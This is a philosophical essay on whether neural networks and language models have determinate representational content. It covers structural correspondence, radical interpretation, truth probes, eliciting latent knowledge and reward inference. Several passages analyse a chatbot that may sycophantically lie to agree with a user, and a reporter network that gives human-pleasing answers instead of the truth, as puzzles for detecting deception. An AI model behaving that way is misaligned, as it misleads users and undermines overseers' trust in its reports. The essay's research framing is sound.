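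Shea's second condition also has a drawback. A system gets its tasks from its history, so the structural theory has to rely on that history to define success. The lucky XOR network therefore has no content again, at least until it has acquired a task.

### Telling the two ends apart

Suppose we settle that the cells' relation corresponds to "is next to" among the four places in the corridor. The cells still fit the corridor in two ways. Cell c1 could stand for the nest and c4 for the bowl, or we could reverse the whole row.

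The reason is that the corridor is symmetric. If σ reshuffles the places in such a way that

H(x, y) ⇔ H(σ(x), σ(y)),

and f is a structural correspondence, then applying f and then σ gives another one. Putnam's permutation changed what the predicates stood for as well as the names. Here H stays exactly as it was, so it doesn't help to insist that H is natural or that the rat exploits it. Four places around a ring would allow eight assignments, and four places that were all equally near each other would allow all 24.

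Irregular structures do better at fixing what each cell stands for. If the gaps between places in the corridor are 1, 2 and 4 metres, no two pairs of places are the same distance apart. If the strength of the connection between two cells depends on the distance between their places, only one assignment of cells to places fits. With a real rat, the corridor doesn't have to be irregular, because c1 is active when the rat is at the nest. On Shea's account, such correlations determine which place each cell stands for, while the structure determines what the relations among the cells stand for.

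### Which unit stands for 3?

The structures in trained networks may be irregular enough to leave only one assignment. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has ten output units, one for each digit, each with 50 incoming weights. Lässig measured the similarity of each pair of units by the angle between their lists of weights, which gives a ten-by-ten table. The task was to work out which unit stood for which digit from this table alone, with the units in shuffled order.

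Lässig first averaged the tables of five networks whose units were in a known order, then compared a shuffled network's table with this reference in all 3,628,800 possible orders and chose the order with the smallest difference. This method identified every unit correctly in networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. In networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38%, where guessing would give 10%. The two kinds of network classified digits about equally well.

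A separate network that Lässig trained to read the tables was right 75% of the time for dropout networks and 25% for standard ones. It did much worse when it was given only the similarities between the unit in question and the other nine, so the relations among those nine mattered too. Lässig also repeated the matching with fewer units. With only two, the results were at chance, because the first unit is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. The advantage over chance grew as Lässig added units, since larger patterns are less likely to be symmetric.

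Relational structure can determine which row of a reference a unit matches, but the label on that row comes from the person who made the reference. Lässig concludes that in dropout networks the relational structure "completely determines what each neuron represents". However, the method assumed that the ten units stood for the ten digits, one each, and it used a reference with the right digit written beside every row. If someone replaced those digits with the names of ten songs, the same procedure would assign a song to each unit, and its answers would be just as consistent.

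Lässig anticipates the complaint that the decoder is external, and answers that the decoder finds structure already in the network, whereas a file format imposes an interpretation on a string of bits. This is true of the pattern of similarities, which even carries over between networks with different hidden layers, but not of the labels. Lässig also grants that the results depend on context, such as knowing what kind of data the networks learned from, but suggests that a decoder could infer this too. In 99.8% of cases, a classifier could tell from a dropout network's weights whether the network had learned digits or items of clothing, but the classifier had learned from labelled examples and had only two options.

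The lower figure of 38% means that separately trained standard networks have less consistent patterns of similarity, so it is harder to match one network to another. It does not mean that their units have less determinate contents. Engineers who ran a standard network on some pictures of 3s would find the unit for 3 straight away.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a more demanding test by Schnaus and colleagues, who had no reference that paired pictures with words. They matched a vision model's categories to a language model's words just by comparing the pattern of similarities among the categories with the pattern among the words. With ten categories, they matched up to 100% correctly, and an image classifier built this way was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is striking evidence that some kinds of thing are related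 in much the same way in pictures and in text. But the researchers still supplied the list of words to choose from, and those words already had meanings.

### Maps made from text

For language models trained only on text, the main alternative to representing the structure of the world is representing the structure of the text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues of the activations that colour words produce in BERT and similar models. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, and the overall arrangement modestly resembled a standard map of the colours themselves. But people also use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the model might match the colours only because it matches how people write about them.

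Williams therefore asks whether such a correspondence passes two tests he adapts from Shea. One is whether later processing depends on the relation among the activations. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that it can. When a model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers add a particular list of numbers to the activation for "Poland". When the researchers added the same list to the activations for "China" and "Somalia", they got "Beijing" and "Mogadishu". This didn't always work, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Still, some models seem to use a single relation for many countries and their capitals.

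The other test is whether the model's success depends on how well its internal structure matches the world. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, uses the model's training to determine what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet and a model still answers "Warsaw". This answer is a success if the model's task is to predict likely text, because most people still write "Warsaw", but a failure if its task is to give the correct capital.

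On Williams's account, a model that has had only pre-training has the first task, while post-training can give it the second.

The task doesn't determine which structure the model uses, though. A pre-trained model could use the real capitals to predict text. Even when it has to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the right answer and then change it. A post-trained model could get the capitals right by relying on which words usually occur together.

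Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model represents which words appear together or which cities are the capitals of which countries. These patterns can differ, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. They would measure how well a pre-trained model predicts text and how often a post-trained model is right.

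The closest experiment so far is from 2023, by Chen, Gan and colleagues. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for cities away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at saying which country a city was in. But both models were only pre-trained, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by how likely the text was, not whether it was true. The researchers also didn't test the rival pattern of word pairings.

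Williams's proposal makes good use of structure. Paris is both the capital of France and the city that people mention most often with France, so we can't tell from a state that concerns only this pair which relation the model tracks. But if the model uses the same relation for every country, then countries like Australia, whose capital is not the city mentioned most often with it, give us evidence about France as well. This test can't separate patterns in the text from patterns in the world in domains where the two match perfectly, but there may be few such domains.

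### Do models converge?

Networks that come to match the structure of the world should also come to match each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that larger vision and language models measure the distances between things in more similar ways, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

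Their main measure used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model placed nearest to it, then did the same for its caption in the language model. If four of the ten are the same, the overlap is 0.4. The average overlap was higher for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways that size alone can inflate such comparisons. Many measures give higher similarity scores to layers with more units, even when the layers are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so models with more layers have more chances of a good match. To correct for both effects, Gröger et al. shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity remained by chance.

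They then compared 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with linear CKA, which uses all the pairwise similarities at once. It fell from 0.89 to 0.39 with Procrustes distance, which compares the overall shapes of the two spaces, and stayed near 0.85 with the overlap of nearest neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are, and they say this refines the original hypothesis without refuting it.

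Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, conclude that the models share broad categories and little else. When the search for neighbours covered 15 million pictures and captions instead of 1,024, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

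In the latest analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both results. Ten neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer than ten out of 1,024, so the larger test is also stricter. In their experiments, the overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues may have lost the wider trend by correcting the best score over all layers. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, this correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three model sizes neither figure means much. In another, Pythia, the correlation hardly changed. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers and prepared the data as in the original study, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge globally is still an open question.

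Part of the disagreement is about what "the same structure" means. Two models can rank pairs of pictures in the same order, from closest together to farthest apart, even if the distances differ. A structural correspondence always holds between particular relations, so it makes little sense to ask whether two models share a structure without specifying the relation.

Even perfect convergence wouldn't show what the models represent. Landau and Keren argue that measures of alignment face the disjunction problem just as correlations do, because they show that two systems organise information similarly but not what either system's states are about or when they are in error. For example, a second classifier trained on the same 1,000 photos of collared dogs and other things may develop the same internal structure as the first, but this wouldn't show whether both represent dogs or both represent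 collars. Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the vehicles, trace their causal role and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a good deal of structure but reject the conclusion that it is the structure of reality. The shared structure might come from the methods that produce the embeddings, how human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. People took the photos and wrote the captions, so models trained on either may share our habits of noticing some things and ignoring others.

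### The collar unit's neighbours

The collar unit has very little structure by itself. It can be more or less active, and we can match its activity to the presence or absence of a dog, a collar or almost anything else. To narrow down what it represents, we have to consider how it relates to other units.

On Shea's account, similarities between the unit's activity and that of other units can't help to determine its content, because later layers in the original classifier don't compare them. Those layers only use the unit's activity to raise the score for "dog". So even if the engineers found that its pattern of activity was similar to those of units that respond to harnesses and scarves, and quite unlike those of units that respond to wolves and foxes, this wouldn't favour "collar". Structure therefore leaves all five of the original candidates open.

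Internal structure might rule out some interpretations in a network that sorted photos into hundreds of categories by comparing activations. If the network used the unit's closeness to the units for wolves and foxes to decide between similar animals, "dog" would fit the unit's place in the pattern, but "collar" wouldn't. Undetached dog parts would still fit as well as dogs, because dog parts resemble wolf parts in whatever ways dogs resemble wolves.

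## Is there a fact about what a model believes?

Causal, teleosemantic and structural theories are accounts of what a system's internal states, or patterns of them, represent. Another tradition attributes beliefs and desires to the system as a whole, based on everything it does. People approach chatbots this way when they say that a model thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Philosophers in this tradition have disagreed since the 1970s about whether there is always one right answer to what a system believes and wants.

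### One answer, two explanations

In Davidson's *radical interpretation*, an interpreter starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or beliefs. Quine's translator faced a similar task, but Davidson's interpreter has slightly better evidence, because they know which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. What people hold true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so the interpreter has to work out both from one kind of evidence. Davidson's solution is a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter makes the speaker as intelligible as possible. If a speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain and concludes that the sentence means that it is raining.

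The principle of charity can leave more than one interpretation open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". The speaker may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations, and that an interpreter may adopt either as long as they use it consistently.

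Desires add a third unknown. Suppose a user tells a chatbot how much they loved the opera house in Australia's capital, then asks which city is the capital, and the chatbot answers "Sydney".

| What the chatbot believes | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital | To give the right answer |
| Canberra is the capital | To agree with the user |

Either pair explains the answer, but the chatbot is mistaken if the first is correct and lying if the second is. We could ask again without mentioning the opera house. An answer of "Canberra" would favour the second pair, though the user's remark might have changed what the chatbot believed. So far, the example shows only that the evidence underdetermines which pair is correct.

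Some rival pairs of beliefs and values fit every choice a system could make. Suppose a model can choose between winning *a* points if it rains tomorrow and winning *b* points if it doesn't. On one interpretation, it thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and values points equally whether or not it rains, so it compares 0.5*a* with 0.5*b*. On another, it thinks the chance of rain is 1/4 but values each point three times as much when it rains, so it compares 0.75*a* (0.25 × 3*a*) with 0.75*b*. On both interpretations, it prefers the rain bet exactly when *a* is greater than *b*.

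The trick works for any beliefs and desires. Let p(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, and u(s, x) the value of getting x in that state. If we divide each probability by a positive factor k(s) and multiply the values in that state by the same factor, then

(p(s) / k(s)) × (k(s) u(s, x)) = p(s) u(s, x).

We also have to rescale the new probabilities to add up to 1, but this changes every option's expected value in the same proportion, so the model's choices stay the same. To reject the second interpretation, we need a further principle, for example that nobody has reason to value points more in the rain.

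### Everything there is to know about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allows far more evidence than Davidson does. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his whole history and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis asks how, and how far, these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, rather than how we could find out what he thinks.

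Lewis's answer relies on six principles from our common-sense understanding of people. His version of charity requires that Karl believe roughly what we would have believed with his evidence, and want roughly what we would have wanted. The principle of rationalization requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The other four principles connect his attitudes to his language. For example, one requires that his words have meanings that make him generally truthful. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes from all his behaviour first, and only then what his words mean. This order is harder to follow with a chatbot, because nearly all it does is produce words.

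Apart from the indeterminacy of reference, Lewis accepts that when no interpretation satisfies all six principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could fit every constraint perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He calls this his "Credo", and it isn't an argument. The betting model doesn't refute him, because charity rules out the strange preference for points in the rain.

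Charity helps less with a model than with Karl. We know roughly what we would want in Karl's place, but it is unclear what we would want in the place of a network trained to predict text and please raters. Several compromises are therefore more likely to be equally good. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he had stated the problem too individualistically, because it also matters what others of Karl's kind are like. A model's kind could be the copies of its weights, other models with the same design, or the people who wrote its training text.

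### Beliefs as patterns

Davidson and Dennett go further than Lewis. According to Byrne's *Interpretivism*, they hold that someone has a belief if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would say so. Lewis isn't an interpretivist in this sense, because he uses his imaginary interpreter only to illustrate a question about how some facts determine others. If two interpretations tie for best, the ideal interpreter would have to conclude that it is indeterminate what the person believes, and an interpretivist can't say that one of the two matches a hidden fact about the person's beliefs.

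Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs can still be real on such a view. He imagines a grid of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few dots out of place, we can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. Similarly, beliefs and desires are real if we can use them to predict what a system will do with much less effort than physics would require, even if some predictions are wrong.

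The same data can contain two such patterns. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about capital cities. On 90 of them, the right answer is also the popular one, and the chatbot gives it. On the other ten, such as the one about Australia, it gives the right answer five times and the popular mistake five times. The interpretations "it says what is true" and "it says what most people think" then each fit 95 answers, but they differ in which five answers count as slips.

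Davidson considers this sort of indeterminacy harmless. He compares rival interpretations to scales of temperature. Water freezes at 0 °C and 32 °F, but the two readings don't conflict, and temperature is still real. Dennett replies that rival interpretations can differ more seriously. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella in slightly different ways and bet on what she will do. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, but neither can use the results to improve their interpretation. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

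The comparison with temperature works when a formula converts each interpretation into the other without changing any prediction, as F = 1.8C + 32 does for the two scales. The betting model has such a formula, but it must convert beliefs and desires together. Davidson could say that only the combination of beliefs and desires is real, but then we would have to give up asking how likely the model thinks rain is. The two interpretations of the chatbot's answers about capitals have no such formula, because they predict different answers to the next tricky question.

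Dennett's conclusion about Brown and Jones also depends on what they allow themselves to look at. He concedes that someone who examined Ella's brain closely enough could predict her behavior, but says that this person would no longer be explaining it by her beliefs and desires. Engineers have no reason to avoid looking inside the chatbot. If they found that it gave the popular answer whenever the user hinted at that answer, they would have explained all ten tricky answers and could ask whether the explanation supports one interpretation over the other.

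### Logging a model's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) turns Lewis's thought experiment into a research project. Although nobody has all the physical facts about a person, engineers have nearly all the computational facts about a network. Chalmers proposes a *thought-logging* system that would use these facts, and facts about the environment where necessary, to list a model's goals, judgements and other propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might first list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

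A list of the concepts active in a model would be easier to produce, but Chalmers argues that the list would leave out what we most need to know. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a model that represents members of some group being denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal. Chalmers doesn't require the model to have a mind. He is willing to count a thermostat as having the goal of reaching 70 degrees, so engineers can begin logging without first deciding whether models are conscious.

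No existing method produces such a log. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than propositions. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it is often wrong about what led to the answer. Probes can find propositions, but usually only those a researcher has thought of in advance. One recent exception uses separate probes to find the names and countries in a text and to detect which name the model has linked to which country. It can therefore extract several facts at once, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

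*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that if a model's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation says they are, several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy all our constraints equally well. A system for logging the model's attitudes would then have no unique set to discover, and what it recorded would depend on its designers' choices. The abstract calls the attitudes "underdetermined", which usually means that the evidence doesn't settle what they are, but its conclusion requires them to be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact to settle. Interpretivism justifies this step because it holds that there are no facts about belief beyond what the best interpretation says.

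Chalmers can avoid the conclusion by rejecting interpretivism. He thinks a theory of content should draw on both the information a state carries and how the system uses it. He accepts that theories based on use alone leave many indeterminacies. But information and use together didn't settle several questions about the collar unit, so rejecting interpretivism doesn't guarantee a unique log.

A stricter requirement of rationality might exclude some logs. Decision theorists have proved *representation theorems*, which let us deduce an agent's probabilities and values from its preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute that these theorems make radical interpretation possible. The betting model illustrates one difficulty. Its preferences are perfectly rational on both interpretations, so to deduce a unique probability of rain we must also assume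 that points are worth the same whatever the weather.

*Narrow content*, which depends only on a system's internal states, makes logging easier when we know little about a model's environment. Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers isn't H₂O. "Water" refers to different liquids there and here, but Chalmers suggests that a log could use a description that suits both, such as "the clear liquid around here". Narrow content doesn't help us choose between logs that fit the same internal states, and it leaves out the causal history that connected "Rex" to Rex.

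We could also accept a family of logs and rely only on the entries they share. This works if the logs differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, by expressing the same facts in different units. But if half of them record that the chatbot believed Sydney was the capital and the other half record that it was lying, we can't use the shared entries to find out whether it lied. Evidence from inside the model is the best hope of ruling out some of the logs, and researchers are already looking for it.

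### What would count as a belief inside a model?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why researchers might look inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour. To find out what probability a person gives an event, an experimenter can ask them for a number x and pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the probability is p expects to earn the most by saying x = p. A language model can't receive the money and might not want it. They also thought models' behaviour was then too limited to reveal much, though this is less true of models that work as agents.

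They propose four standards for counting an internal state as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* requires the state to track the truth on subjects the model should know about. *Coherence* requires the probabilities read from the state to fit together logically, so if "Canberra is the capital" gets 0.9, its negation should get about 0.1. *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the state to work in different domains, such as geography and arithmetic. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output.

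Radical interpretation also relies on accuracy and coherence, because the interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right and mostly rational. Herrmann and Levinstein apply similar assumptions to a state inside the model, so their approach still needs charity. But a state that met all four standards would be much harder to dismiss as a convenient fiction than an interpretation based on behaviour alone.

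Early truth probes, trained to tell true statements from false ones, often failed to generalise. In 2024, two research groups reported that probes trained on statements without "not" misclassified the negated versions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that this failure depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, they got negated statements almost completely the wrong way round, rating false ones as true and true ones as false. We would expect this if the probes were detecting which words belong together, since "Paris" and "France" also belong together in "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement, so the failure in early layers doesn't show that the model lacked a representation of truth.

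In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in the same way. Linear probes generalised well across most of these domains. The similarity between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicted how well each would work in the other's domain. The researchers also erased directions one at a time and found some that served every domain, some that served only one and some that served a few. If the model uses several of these, there may be no fact about which one is *the* direction for truth.

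Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a truth direction could arise from predicting text. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. This gives the direction a plausible function, but that function may be to track whether a text is reliable rather than whether a statement is true. The two are correlated in such data, so tracking either could improve the model's predictions.

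Another test for belief compares a model's statements with its choices. If a model gives an event a probability of 60% but rejects a bet on it that pays two to one, we might doubt that it has a coherent belief about the event. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. When less capable models answered different versions of a question, their answers sometimes seemed to express the same underlying quantity on different numerical scales. Davidson's comparison fits this case well, because there can be a fact about the quantity even if the model reports it inconsistently.

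*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also addresses whose beliefs these are. The researchers let a model reason for a while, ran several separate continuations from that point, and compared the beliefs each expressed. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. Anyone keeping a log would therefore have to specify whether an entry describes the model in general or one instance of it at a particular stage.

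### What is true and what a human would think

Truth probes face a version of the collar problem that matters especially for AI safety. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a diamond in a vault, a camera filming it, and a network that predicts what the camera will show. Engineers train a second network, the "reporter", to use the first network's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

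The engineers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In all of these cases, the true answer is also what a human watching the video would think, so training does not favor a reporter that gives the true answer over one that gives the human's answer. If a thief took the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the first reporter would answer that the diamond was gone, and the second would answer that it was still there.

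Coherence doesn't separate them. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that trains a probe without any labels, using only pairs of statements and their negations. If the probe gives a statement the value p⁺ and its negation p⁻, training reduces

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving both statements 0.5. For "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a probe for truth gives 0 to the statement and 1 to its negation, so the total is zero. A probe for what most people think might give 1 and 0, and the total is again zero because popular opinion, though wrong here, is coherent.

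To tell whether a probe tracks the truth or what someone thinks, researchers need cases in which the two differ. The closest test so far comes from Ying and colleagues, whose probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectations. The probes may have tracked something that normally goes with truth, or the model may represent truth differently when it is flattering someone. Post-training moved the direction for sycophantic lying further from the others, which suggests that training can change how a model encodes these distinctions.

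In the vault case, whether there is a fact to find depends on what the first network had to learn. If its training videos sometimes showed the picture falling over to reveal an empty stand, it could predict them better by tracking the diamond as well as what the camera showed. It would then probably have separate states for the two, and engineers would have to work out which was which. But if no video ever revealed the difference, representing the diamond separately would not have improved the network's predictions, and there might be no fact about whether it knows that the diamond has gone.

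Even where models represent the truth, their activations may not contain much more of it than their outputs do. Burns and colleagues reported that activations could indicate the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) revisits the issue and answers "Mostly Not" in its full title. If this is right, most wrong answers are simply mistakes, and the second row of the table about Sydney describes an exception.

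### From representations to an agent's beliefs

A belief must guide action as well as track truth. Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein consider these two requirements separately in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models satisfy the main theories of representation, because the models' states carry information, affect their output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection. They are more cautious about action. In their view, a chatbot has beliefs and desires only if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. They find signs of this in how models play games, but conclude that the evidence is not decisive.

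Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike other minds that no determinate fact settles how our existing concepts apply to them. In that case, we could know everything about a model's states and plans and still have to decide whether to call any of them beliefs. Chalmers's generalised attitudes are one way to decide, since he stipulates a use of the words that doesn't depend on their ordinary associations.

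Shea argues in a 2026 paper that being an agent limits what a system's states can represent. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise the argument, realists about representation usually assign content to each state largely independently of the others. Shea thinks an agent's representations must be reasonably coherent, and that the agent must have some mechanism for keeping them coherent. He concludes that realists should borrow from interpretivism and assign contents to all of an agent's states together.

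Suppose we interpret one of a coding agent's states as "the file is saved in this folder" and another as "this folder is empty". Both interpretations could be correct if the system were a collection of independent detectors, but we should expect an agent that has to act on both states to detect and resolve the conflict. If it doesn't, we have probably misread one of the states, or the system is less of an agent than we thought. Engineers can test this by creating such conflicts and checking whether the system resolves them.

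Shea's requirement could settle what many individual states represent, much as a crossword's intersecting words rule out answers that fit a single clue. But it can't rule out interpretations that reinterpret all the states together. Putnam's permutation leaves all the logical relations between sentences unchanged, so it never makes a coherent agent incoherent. The betting model's beliefs and desires are likewise coherent on both interpretations.

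Frances Egan denies that there are such contents to discover. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* explains her view with the example of the retina. Its cells compute a mathematical function that makes sharp changes in light stand out. In our surroundings, such changes usually mark the edges of objects, so it is convenient to say that the retina represents edges. For Egan, this is only a *gloss* that helps us understand what the computation is good for, and the cells really represent the function's inputs and outputs. On the same view, a language model represents lists of numbers, and "it believes Canberra is the capital" is a useful summary of what its computation achieves in our world. Several logs could then be equally acceptable as glosses for different purposes.

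Facchin objects that the mathematical contents are indeterminate too. A device that adds numbers from 1 to 9 turns 7 and 9 into 16. We can also interpret its states as American presidents in order of office, so that it turns Jackson and Harrison into Lincoln. For a computer, the engineers' conventions support the numerical interpretation, but Egan can't rely on them if the system is supposed to have its mathematical contents regardless of anyone's interests.

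Facchin also argues that we sometimes need the gloss to explain what a system does. Altering a photo of a dog too slightly for anyone to notice can make a classifier label it "ostrich". The classifier has computed its function correctly, so to call the result a misclassification, we have to say that the label is about ostriches and the photo shows a dog. Egan might reply that it is an error only by the standards of the classifier's users. That is reasonable for a classifier, but by users' standards we can judge only that the chatbot's answer "Sydney" was wrong, not whether the chatbot was mistaken or lying. We would expect different answers from a mistaken chatbot and a lying one when nobody mentions the opera house.

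## Is there a fact about what a model is aiming at?

A mistaken chatbot and a lying one differ in what they are trying to do when they answer "Sydney". Researchers often describe an agent's aim with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action the agent could take. They describe its behaviour with a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a higher total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy. This is difficult even when the agent never makes mistakes, because the same policy is optimal for many reward functions.

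### One policy, many rewards

Some cases are trivial. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and if every reward is zero, all policies are optimal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

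R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is a discount, so a reward that comes one step later counts for only γ times as much.

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall. It can go straight out to the street, or first fetch a parcel from the storeroom and take it out to the street. It can also wait in the storeroom. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 20 for the storeroom and 0 for the hall and the street.

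| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to street | 5 | 5 |
| Hall to storeroom | 0 | 18 |
| Storeroom to street | 10 | −10 |
| Wait in storeroom | 0 | −2 |

With the original rewards, fetching the parcel and taking it out earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 5 for going straight out. With the shaped rewards it earns 18 + 0.9 × (−10), which is also 9. A robot already in the storeroom originally earned 10 by leaving and nothing by waiting for ever. With the shaped rewards it loses 10 by leaving, but it would lose 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, or 20 in total, by waiting for ever, so it still leaves. Shaping lowers the total for every course of action by the potential of the starting state, so the best course stays the same.

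The original rewards seem to describe a robot that aims to deliver parcels, and the shaped rewards one that aims to get to the storeroom and stay there. If the robot plans perfectly, we can't tell from its behaviour which description is right, even if we move it to a building with a different layout. Choosing between the descriptions may be as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since no prediction depends on the choice.

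But the predictions do change if the robot looks only one move ahead. With the original rewards, such a robot goes straight out, because 5 is more than 0. With the shaped rewards, it goes to the storeroom for 18 and then stays there, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. So we could tell the two reward functions apart if we knew how the robot plans.

### Bad at one aim or good at another

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent's preferences when we don't know how it plans. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer sees only the policy, p(R), but knows it and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, every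 reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner would turn that reward function into the same policy.

The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

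- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner always picks the highest immediate reward, so they never make a mistake.
- The person loses 1 for doing exactly what they do and nothing otherwise, and the planner always picks the lowest immediate reward, so everything they do is a mistake.

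Any planner and reward function that together produce a policy contain enough information to reconstruct it, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The three absurd explanations are only a few lines of code longer than the policy.

A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is nearly as simple. If a planner p and rewards R explain the behaviour, so do the rewards −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its rewards before applying p. Suppose a grandmaster wants to win at chess and plays well. On the reversed explanation, the grandmaster wants to lose but reliably chooses the moves least likely to lead to a loss. A machine that accepted this explanation and tried to help would make the grandmaster lose.

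The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. Yet we often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which we can't learn from observation alone.

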